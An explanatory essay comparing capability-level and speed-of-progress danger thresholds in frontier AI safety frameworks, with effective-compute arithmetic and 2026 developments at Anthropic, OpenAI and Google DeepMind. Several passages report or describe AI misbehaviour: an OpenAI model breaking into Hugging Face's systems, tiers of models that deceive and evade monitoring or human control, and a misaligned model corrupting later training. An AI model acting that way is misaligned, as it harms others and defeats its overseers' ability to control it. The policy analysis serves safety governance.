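# Capability levels or speed of progress: two ways to set danger thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

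## What does it mean to set a danger threshold by level or by speed?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities in its models would call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

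Most frontier AI safety frameworks center on capability thresholds, which mark when stronger safeguards or further analysis are due. Nearly all of these thresholds describe what a model can do, but a few describe how fast AI is progressing.

### Threshold, test, safeguard

The design goes back to having developers ask themselves which abilities they would today be unprepared to handle safely if their models turned out to have them (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). Each answer becomes a conditional promise. If tests show that a model has the ability, the developer will apply a stated safeguard, or stop advancing its models until that safeguard is ready.

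Biological weapons are the usual example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A developer can test for this with an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. The safeguards include classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, access controls for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

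Speed plays no part in a threshold set by level. A model that reaches the level after ten years of slow work needs the same classifiers as one that reaches it in a single jump. Some of these thresholds do mention a date. OpenAI, for instance, judges a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, but the date only sets the baseline for what a novice could do without the model.

The "then" part of some if-then commitments has weakened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

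Arguments about AI policy tend to turn into arguments about how quickly AI will advance, and Painter finds the if-then form attractive because it lets people sidestep them. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept a conditional promise, because if they are right, it will never require them to do anything. A threshold set by speed makes the disputed pace of progress relevant again, this time as something to measure.

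### Two rules for one score

Let C(t) stand for the capability score of a developer's best model at time t, counted in years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to models' results on many benchmarks, is a score of this sort. A level-based threshold needs one further number, a mark L:

- Level rule: fires when C(t) ≥ L.

A rate-based threshold needs two: a baseline rate b, which is the yearly gain that counts as normal, and a multiple k:

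- Rate rule: fires when [C(t) − C(t − 1)] / b ≥ k.

Anthropic's current policy contains a rule of the second form, with k set at 2. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes the same kind of rule. It takes the pace of software progress in 2020–23 as the baseline and treats a doubling of that pace as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. The developer would have to see three years' worth of progress within 18 months, a period long enough that one lucky result is unlikely to trigger the warning.

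In an example with invented scores, the danger mark is L = 150, the baseline is b = 10 points a year, and k = 2.

| Case | Score a year ago | Score now | Gain ÷ baseline | Level rule | Rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and slow | 110 | 120 | 1.0 | does not fire | does not fire |
| Low and fast | 95 | 120 | 2.5 | does not fire | fires |
| High and slow | 152 | 160 | 0.8 | fires | does not fire |
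| High and fast | 135 | 160 | 2.5 | fires | fires |

The rules disagree in the two middle rows. The low-and-fast developer has no model that can do anything on the danger list, so a level rule gives it no reason to act. But it is 30 points from the mark and gaining 25 a year, which leaves about 14 months to get its safeguards ready, where a developer at the baseline pace would have three years. A speed rule gives the high-and-slow developer no reason to act, even though its model can already do something on the danger list and slower progress does not make that model less dangerous.

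If a developer's best score never falls, a level rule stays triggered once it has been triggered, but a rate rule can switch off when progress slows. For example, if the high-and-fast developer drops back to 10 points a year, the rate rule switches off at a score of 170, even though the company then has its most capable model so far.

Testers can assess a capability level by examining one model on its own, whereas a rate of progress depends on a developer's whole series of models. This difference led Anthropic to make two statements in November 2026 that seem contradictory at first. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the model had probably not met the rate-based threshold. A securities filing dated one day later said the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall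 rate of progress.

A rate rule also requires more of the score than a level rule does, because a point gained at the top of the scale has to represent as much progress as a point gained at the bottom. Suppose a developer's scores in three successive years are 10, 11 and 12, so that progress looks steady. If the developer reports the squares instead, the scores become 100, 121 and 144, the gains are 21 and then 23, and progress seems to be speeding up. Under a level rule, the verdicts stay the same as long as the threshold L is squared too. It is far from obvious that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale of any existing benchmark.

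### Faster than what?

The baseline b can be a pace of progress observed in the past, or an estimate of how fast progress would be now if AI were not helping with the research. The two can easily differ.

Suppose a developer used to gain 10 points a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so without AI it would now gain 5, but with AI doing much of the research it still gains 10. AI has doubled the pace the developer would otherwise have, yet the pace is the same as before. When Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026, it said it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, since the slowdown from other causes might go on cancelling the speed-up from AI. Its rule now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended pace it observed before such contributions.

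Or suppose the developer buys many more chips and gains 20 points this year, but would have gained 18 without any help from AI. Progress is twice as fast as in the past, but little of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic's policy excludes this case by requiring that the automation of research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Forethought has a similar condition but is more cautious while the cause is unknown. It recommends that a company seeing three years of progress in 18 months pause at least temporarily while it works out the cause.

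### What is going faster?

"AI has doubled the pace" could refer to researchers' productivity, the pace at which algorithms improve, or the pace at which models become more capable overall. Readers of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy could take its phrase about doubling the rate of progress to mean researchers' productivity, and Anthropic changed the text in April to make clear that it meant aggregate capability. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly calls OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold acceleration "hardly falsifiable" as written.

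The gap between these quantities is large, which is easiest to see with effective compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less of it, so we can express an algorithmic improvement as a multiplier. For example, a method that halves the compute needed has a multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute times this multiplier. If a developer uses three times as much compute as last year, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown ninefold.

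Because the gains multiply, doubling the pace squares the yearly factor. Anthropic works through the example in a footnote. If a normal year brings 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute, two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, and a developer moving at double the rate gets the 81 in one year. (In the notation used earlier, C would be the logarithm of effective compute, so that each multiplication by nine adds the same number of points.)

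Suppose the developer's training compute keeps growing at 3× a year. Algorithms then have to supply the remaining 27×, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. So doubling the overall pace means tripling the algorithmic pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to get a factor of about 2.5 to 3, and allows for a range of 2 to 3.

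Algorithmic progress depends in turn on research labour, from both people and AI systems, and on compute for the experiments that show which ideas work. In the simplest model, which weights the two equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. Tripling that pace with no extra compute for experiments takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times the pace becomes 4 to 9 times the labour. These figures change with the weights. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which lowers the ninefold figure to about 7.4. Tadepalli also points out that a company whose researchers had sped up would have good reason to buy more experimental compute, in which case AI would account for less of the acceleration.

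With equal weights, if AI doubles what researchers get done, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Algorithms account for half of overall progress in Anthropic's example, so overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. A company that confused the productivity uplift of 2 with the progress multiplier of 1.2 would believe it had crossed a threshold that was still a long way off.

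An uplift from AI of 4 to 9 times is only enough to reach double speed. Cotra argues that the uplift must keep rising to maintain that speed, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, each further gain takes more work, and the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. After several months of acceleration, the uplift might need to be around tenfold, though Cotra calls this figure very uncertain.

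Productivity uplift needs a careful definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold uplift means the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. Researchers can measure something similar on a single task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which participants tried to make a training script run faster, those using a newer Anthropic model needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it did not directly measure uplift over working without AI.

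Counts of output are a poor substitute for measuring productivity. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) on researcher uplift at Anthropic shows how wide the gap could be. If coding became at least 23 times faster but research still depended heavily on other tasks, researchers would shift their time to those tasks. Their code output would then rise eightfold, but their productivity only 2.75-fold.

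Effective compute has its own weakness, because an algorithm's multiplier can depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a change to a model's architecture is worth 1.1× in a small run and 4× in one that uses 100,000 times the compute. Two developers with the same algorithms could then report different rates of progress if they measured at different scales.

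### Where speed fits among other thresholds

Companies and researchers have proposed several other ways to set a danger threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes four.

Compute thresholds are based on the computing resources used to train a model. They are easy to measure, but algorithmic progress keeps making smaller training runs more dangerous, and the Forum recommends them only as a first filter. Risk thresholds limit the estimated probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. They address what people care about, but AI lacks the accident data that aviation has. Capability thresholds, the most common type, are a better indicator of danger than compute and are easier to measure than risk, though they can miss how people will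 use a system once it is released. Setting an outcome-based threshold involves starting from an intolerable result, identifying the scenarios that would lead to it, and assessing whether the model would uniquely enable one of them.

All four are levels in the sense used here, because each compares a quantity at a single moment with a fixed mark. The brief lists no threshold for speed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, takes a similar approach by requiring large developers to describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But in March 2025, a month after the Forum's brief, Anthropic set a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling."

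Rate-based thresholds appear only for AI research and development (AI R&D), the work that produces more capable models. Developers use levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and even for AI R&D they often use a level alongside the rate. Anthropic's threshold is also met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, whatever the pace of progress. Forethought adds a test of whether AI can carry out research tasks on its own, in case the acceleration comes too suddenly for a measured doubling to give warning. Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D only in October 2024. Until then, its policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other servers and keep itself running. Painter came to see automated AI research as the more important turning point of the two because, once AI systems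 do the research, it is hard to put an upper bound on how fast they will improve, and therefore hard to rule out any of the other dangers on the list.

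## Why treat the speed of progress as a danger in itself?

The argument for rate-based thresholds has three premises. Safeguards, tests and institutions take calendar time to build. Faster progress brings more capability in that time. And if AI is causing the acceleration, the acceleration may reinforce itself. The first two premises apply to fast progress from any source, while the third applies only when AI is driving it.

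### Preparation takes calendar time

Suppose a safeguard takes T years to build and a developer's models gain v points a year on a capability score. To finish in time, the developer has to start work while its models are at least v × T points below the danger mark. If the safeguard takes 18 months, a developer gaining 10 points a year can wait until its models are 15 points below the mark, but one gaining 25 a year has to start at 37.5 points below. The low-and-fast developer in the earlier example has only 30 points to go, so if it started now, it would not finish the safeguard in time.

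This assumes that preparation doesn't speed up along with capability. If AI also helped the fast developer build safeguards 2.5 times as quickly, 15 points would be enough again. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons to doubt that preparation will keep up. Safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if models hide their misbehaviour, so AI may speed up safety work less. Workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain, and policymakers in a hurry may write rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

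Physical defences can be slow too. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan worry that defenders might not be able to develop and distribute protective equipment before an attack with an engineered virus. Chan and colleagues also think AI could help, because better forecasting could warn of attacks and rapid progress could push governments to act. But a defence is ready only when its slowest part is, so AI would have to speed up the slow steps.

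Fast progress also strains the safety framework itself. Forethought points out that a company would have to repeat its tests more often and get outside opinions on important decisions more quickly. Its staff would have less time to explore each new model for dangers they hadn't thought to test for, and an employee who saw the company breaking its own policy would have less time to speak up. Outsiders would be even worse off. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expect faster research to widen the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones the public can see.

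Slowing AI progress helps only if people can use the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own and so gave researchers little to study. Today's models give them more to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

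Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies with the analogy of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough if the driver can't see the edge, and the only safe choice is to stop. The two disagree about whether, during a slowdown, safety research would show where the danger lies before the models got there.

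### When AI speeds up AI research

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Davidson used an example to show how the feedback could work. One AI worker writes a research paper a month. After three papers it has learned how to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can now run two workers. The next doubling of efficiency takes four papers, but two workers can write those in two months, so progress has sped up even though ideas have become harder to find. If the next doubling had taken eight papers, the two workers would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed. So in this example, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

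If every doubling takes a third more research than the last, the doublings take 3 months, 2 months, 1.33 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to nine months. Software can't improve without limit, so the doublings must eventually stop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore assumes that research yields less and less as software nears its limits. Even so, it estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8.

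There is little evidence on how much more effort each doubling takes. Davidson cited an analysis of image-recognition algorithms in which each doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the one before. That increase is just small enough for progress to accelerate, but the data were noisy and might be a poor guide to the algorithms behind much more capable AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) later concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

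Davidson considered limited computing power for experiments the strongest objection. However many AI researchers a company has, they may have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish. Davidson suggested ways around this, such as running smaller experiments, stopping them early and planning them better. A commenter on the talk pointed out that academic and open-source researchers far outnumber those at the leading AI companies but have made relatively little progress on language models, presumably because they lack computing power. Fist and Khan add that AI may improve quickly in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work.

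The experts at the July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. But the argument about preparation time holds even if an explosion doesn't last. Davidson noted that even if the feedback died out, progress could temporarily be ten times as fast as before. If algorithms kept improving at that rate for a year, they would become about 10,000 times as efficient.

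### Forethought's threefold danger line

Forethought's note of 24 March 2025, which Davidson wrote and describes as rough, turns these worries into a threshold. It sets the threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in that period, it would halve every 4 months at three times the speed.

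Three halvings in a year would multiply effective compute by eight through better algorithms alone. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system. AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks to triple the pace, and Davidson expects that progress could become much faster soon afterwards.

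Because the line itself is so dangerous, Forethought wants companies to act on earlier signs, such as the doubling of the pace described above. For a company whose training needs used to halve every year, this means they fall to an eighth within 18 months. Forethought recommends measuring every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, and not just a plausible one, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough, because a lucky streak is less of a concern.

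A doubling gives no useful warning if progress speeds up suddenly. Suppose the pace triples overnight. After x months, the most recent 18 months contain 18 + 2x months' worth of progress at the old pace. That total reaches three years' worth only when x is 9, so the company would get the warning nine months after crossing the danger line, or three months after with the shorter measurement.

Forethought's other warning sign covers this case. It is AI that can do enough research tasks by itself that it might soon triple the pace of progress. A company could try a model on ten research tasks and argue that a model that completes fewer than five won't speed up research much. The test only has to be easy enough that no model that fails it could plausibly triple the pace, so it doesn't have to show how large the acceleration would be.

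If a model passes but the company doubts it could speed up research much, Forethought recommends a pause while a few employees use the model in a randomised trial. A company that then decides to go ahead should review the decision every month for six months.

After either warning sign, the company should pause development unless it already has strong protections:

- **Security:** Neither a well-resourced state nor the company's own AI can break through its defences.
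- **Control of its models:** A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, can't corrupt the training of later models.
- **Outside oversight:** A responsible third party has to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

Forethought also suggests, with somewhat lower priority, that the company set a speed limit based on how fast it can advance safely with its current procedures. A large exception would let the company break the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Davidson is least sure about a proposal to use more than twice as much computing power for AI that works on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) as for AI that works on capabilities.

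### The case for levels

Harm comes from what a model can do, so rapid progress among weak models may harm no one. Davidson said in a talk that running Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, ten times more efficiently would have been "kind of cool," but that the same gain for AI that can do all of a company's research would be like increasing a workforce from 30 million people to 300 million. The improvement is equally fast in both cases, and the second is alarming only because the AI is more capable.

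Supporters of levels can also deal with the shortage of preparation time by setting the mark lower, so that safeguards are due well before a model becomes dangerous. But the margin has to be v × T, so they still need to estimate speed, and a margin chosen at the old pace is too small once the pace doubles. They could update the margin as the pace changes, using speed to place the capability threshold without giving speed a threshold of its own. This only works for dangers that someone has already identified. Nobody can set a capability threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, so unusually fast progress may be the only warning.

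### Sorting AI by how much it speeds up labour

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes a measure with elements of both approaches, which describes what a system can do in units of speed. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), Greenblatt calls a system a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is employees with only the AI publicly available in January 2023. The definition assumes that the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries and has had perhaps six months to get used to it.

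Greenblatt prefers this measure to overall progress because overall progress also depends on things outside the AI, such as how much computing power the company has for experiments. Let Y be the labour acceleration and c the share of the gain that is lost because experiments are short of computing power. Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress, which gives:

Overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − c)]

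A 3x AI makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast if nothing is lost, and 1.4 times as fast if half the gain is lost. Greenblatt's best guess is 1.6 times for a 3x AI and 3.2 times for a 10x AI. The formula implies that doubling the speed of overall progress would take a 3.5x AI if nothing is lost, and a 6x AI if half the gain is lost. Two companies could therefore cross the same rate-based threshold with AI systems of very different abilities.

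That is a drawback for Greenblatt, who wants to discuss how likely AI systems are to be misaligned and what to do about it, because the answer depends on the systems themselves. But overall progress is the better measure for preparation time, because it determines how soon the next dangerous ability arrives.

The definition also has a gap. A commenter pointed out that companies now use AI to generate and grade training data in ways that faster employees might not be able to replace, so a fairly modest model could already count as a 2x AI. Greenblatt answered that the measure covers only work that employees would typically do. The commenter replied that the measure could then miss an AI that is mediocre at employees' work but so good at mass-producing training exercises that it sets off runaway progress. One suggestion in the discussion was to add a second test for when overall progress becomes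 more than 1.5 times as fast, perhaps regardless of the cause.

### Should the cause of the speed-up matter?

If the harm is lost preparation time, acceleration from more computing power should seemingly count too. The definition of effective compute in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* implies that a doubling takes a developer equally far whether it comes from chips or from better software. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) attributes a speed-up in general AI capabilities mainly to models using more computing power to work through a problem before they answer. People building safeguards lost time to that speed-up whether or not AI had contributed to the research behind it.

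Anthropic's threshold nevertheless requires AI to be a plausible cause. Forethought says that many of the protections may still be needed if something else is the cause, but it doesn't work out which ones.

The best reply is that only an AI-driven speed-up can be expected to compound. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, a developer using chips alone to double its pace would have to multiply its training compute by 27 every year, reaching 729 times the starting amount after two years. It would soon run out of money, chips and electricity. When AI does the research, each improvement can help produce the next without any new chips.

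Forethought has another reason to treat chips differently from software. Companies have to wait for new generations of chips and raise the money to buy them, and their competitors can see roughly how much computing power they have. Software progress is much harder to observe, so a company may become less careful simply because it can't rule out that a rival is racing ahead. But a software breakthrough by human researchers would be just as hard to observe, so this reason doesn't justify counting only the progress that AI causes.

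A speed-up caused by AI can compound, which is a good reason to worry more about the next year. But the preparation time already lost is the same whatever the cause. The causes also overlap, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and a company that buys more chips can run more of them. Checking whether AI caused the speed-up therefore makes sense in a threshold meant to catch a feedback loop. A developer that adopts such a threshold still needs another rule that brings its testing and safeguards forward whenever progress is fast for any reason.

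Amodei now treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, as a separate problem from the pace of the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and lists pacing the frontier as a different principle. As a first step towards the speed limits, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. Even a much longer wait would apply only to AI's part in the research, so a company could still move faster by buying more chips.

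## What do the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others say?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set some AI R&D thresholds by capability level and others by speed of progress. OpenAI's speed threshold is five times the pace of 2024, and the company promises to halt development if a model meets it. Google's speed threshold has no number, and meeting it leads mainly to tighter security and a review of how Google uses the model. The frameworks that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 have no speed threshold.

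### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses "AI self-improvement" to mean AI's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the AI itself more capable. Before April 2025, self-improvement was part of a wider category called model autonomy. OpenAI made it a separate category because it saw a distinct risk of "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities."

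That reason is about speed, but OpenAI defines the High threshold as a capability level. A model meets it if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. The year only sets the point of comparison, as 2021 does in OpenAI's biological threshold.

Counting in assistants is close to Greenblatt's idea of measuring an AI system by how much it speeds up a company's staff. It also means that whether a model reaches the threshold depends on how people at OpenAI use it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. The threshold refers to every researcher,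 though, and the help was spread very unevenly. The median researcher was spending a little over $600 a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent upwards of $7,000. A day of agent effort may also be worth much less than a day of a good engineer's work, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that each researcher had the equivalent of three assistants.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern," which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. How far an intern is from a mid-career engineer is a matter of judgement, but one test result suggests that some distance remained. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its new flagship model real bugs from the company's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent, below the score OpenAI treats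 as indicating High capability.

When a model crosses the High line for self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its "High standard." The other categories require more. A model rated High for biology also needs safeguards against misuse before it is released to outsiders, and one rated High for cyberattacks needs those plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise lists security controls as the response to High self-improvement. Under a separate heading on models that can act alone for long stretches, OpenAI also lists a potential response for any model rated High or Critical in any category, which is a report on misalignment safeguards.

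OpenAI justifies the High threshold with a version of the argument about preparation time. Reaching it suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and by then the company needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical threshold will require. Of these three, OpenAI set a standard only for security.

### Fully automated research, or five times the speed

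In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. The threshold combines a capability level with a speed of progress, and meeting either is enough. The capability level, which OpenAI calls the "leading indicator," is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The speed criterion, the "lagging indicator," is met if the model causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months.

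OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models. It suggests that the accelerated version might take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means at least three, OpenAI would go through about three such steps before it could confirm that the faster pace had lasted.

The baseline is the actual pace of a single past year, not an estimate of how fast OpenAI would be moving today without AI. So if ideas become harder to find and AI only makes up for the slowdown, the clause isn't met. The word "causing" rules out a fivefold speed-up that comes from chips alone, but OpenAI doesn't explain what to do when chips and AI each contribute. It also doesn't say how to measure a generation. Someone who thought o1 to o3 was an unusually big step would set a stricter test than someone who thought it was typical.

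Progress at five times the normal pace requires far more than progress at twice the pace, because the gains multiply. If 2024 was a normal year, with ninefold growth in effective compute as in Anthropic's example, five such years multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000. If all of that happens in one year and training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 3⁹, which is nine normal years of algorithmic progress. With labour and experimental compute weighted equally, and no extra chips for experiments, that takes 81 times the labour, compared with nine times to double the overall pace.

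The exact figure of 81 means little because it depends on the weights and on treating a model generation as a fixed amount of effective compute. But AI that multiplied a company's research labour by anything like that much would probably include agents that OpenAI already regarded as superhuman scientists. The leading indicator would therefore probably be met before the lagging one, and the objection that OpenAI's speed threshold comes too late is based on the gap between them.

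If either sign appears, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

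### What a Critical finding led to in 2026

The self-improvement and cybersecurity thresholds have the same "halt further development" clause, but so far only a cybersecurity finding has tested it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Because of that doubt, it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

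That was a partial halt. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned such run was still on hold. The company was responding both to the cyber finding and to an incident in which a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released Astra after concluding that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

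OpenAI introduced selective pauses and new controls for about four weeks before the release, although a literal reading of its framework might have suggested a full stop. The same could happen with self-improvement, but cybersecurity is an imperfect guide because many of Astra's safeguards are meant to stop customers from using it to attack someone and would not slow AI research at OpenAI itself. The internal monitoring is more relevant, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

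### Is version 2 still in force?

OpenAI called the framework a "living document" when it published version 2. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, but gave no date. In the September system card for Astra, OpenAI still assessed the model for High and Critical capability in the three categories of version 2, which include self-improvement.

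In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks.

The new document adds levels and no speeds. It places self-improvement under "loss of control," the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sorts models into three tiers:

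- A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow situations where someone has prompted it heavily.
- A tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert doing complex, sustained work, and it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.
- A tier 3 model outdoes the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide well enough that monitoring can't rule out its evading human control.

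The tiers combine skill with stealth, whereas the Preparedness Framework's self-improvement thresholds concern only research. A model that excelled at AI research but couldn't deceive anyone wouldn't fit neatly into either of the upper tiers, but it could be Critical under the older framework. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

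### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and two of them concern machine-learning research and development.

"ML R&D acceleration level 1" is defined by the speed of progress. A model reaches it once people have used it to accelerate AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." "ML R&D automation level 1" is defined by capability, and a model reaches it when it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost. This second threshold is demanding if "any team" means whichever team one picks, as it seems to.

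The acceleration level is worded in the past tense, so a newly trained model can't be at that level, however capable it is, because it hasn't sped anything up yet. Researchers first have to use it, their work has to lead to better AI, and someone then has to compare the pace of progress with the earlier pace. Testers could in principle establish that a model is at the automation level before anyone had put it to work. If Google built a model able to replace whole research teams and never used it, the model would be at the automation level but not the acceleration level.

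This fits awkwardly with Google's testing schedule. Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have changed enough. But a model could reach the acceleration level without changing, because more teams had built it into their work. Google does have ways to notice this, since it continues its risk management after release and, unusually, can use its own progress at accelerating AI research as evidence for these two levels.

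Google accepts that evidence for AI research because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort than it does into drawing out a model's abilities. With biological weapons or cyberattacks, somebody outside the company may try much harder than Google's testers did, so Google wants those tests to err on the side of caution. In AI research, if Google's own researchers can't get much acceleration out of a model, others probably can't either. This seems reasonable for most users, though a rival with better tools for managing agents might get more out of the same model without trying any harder.

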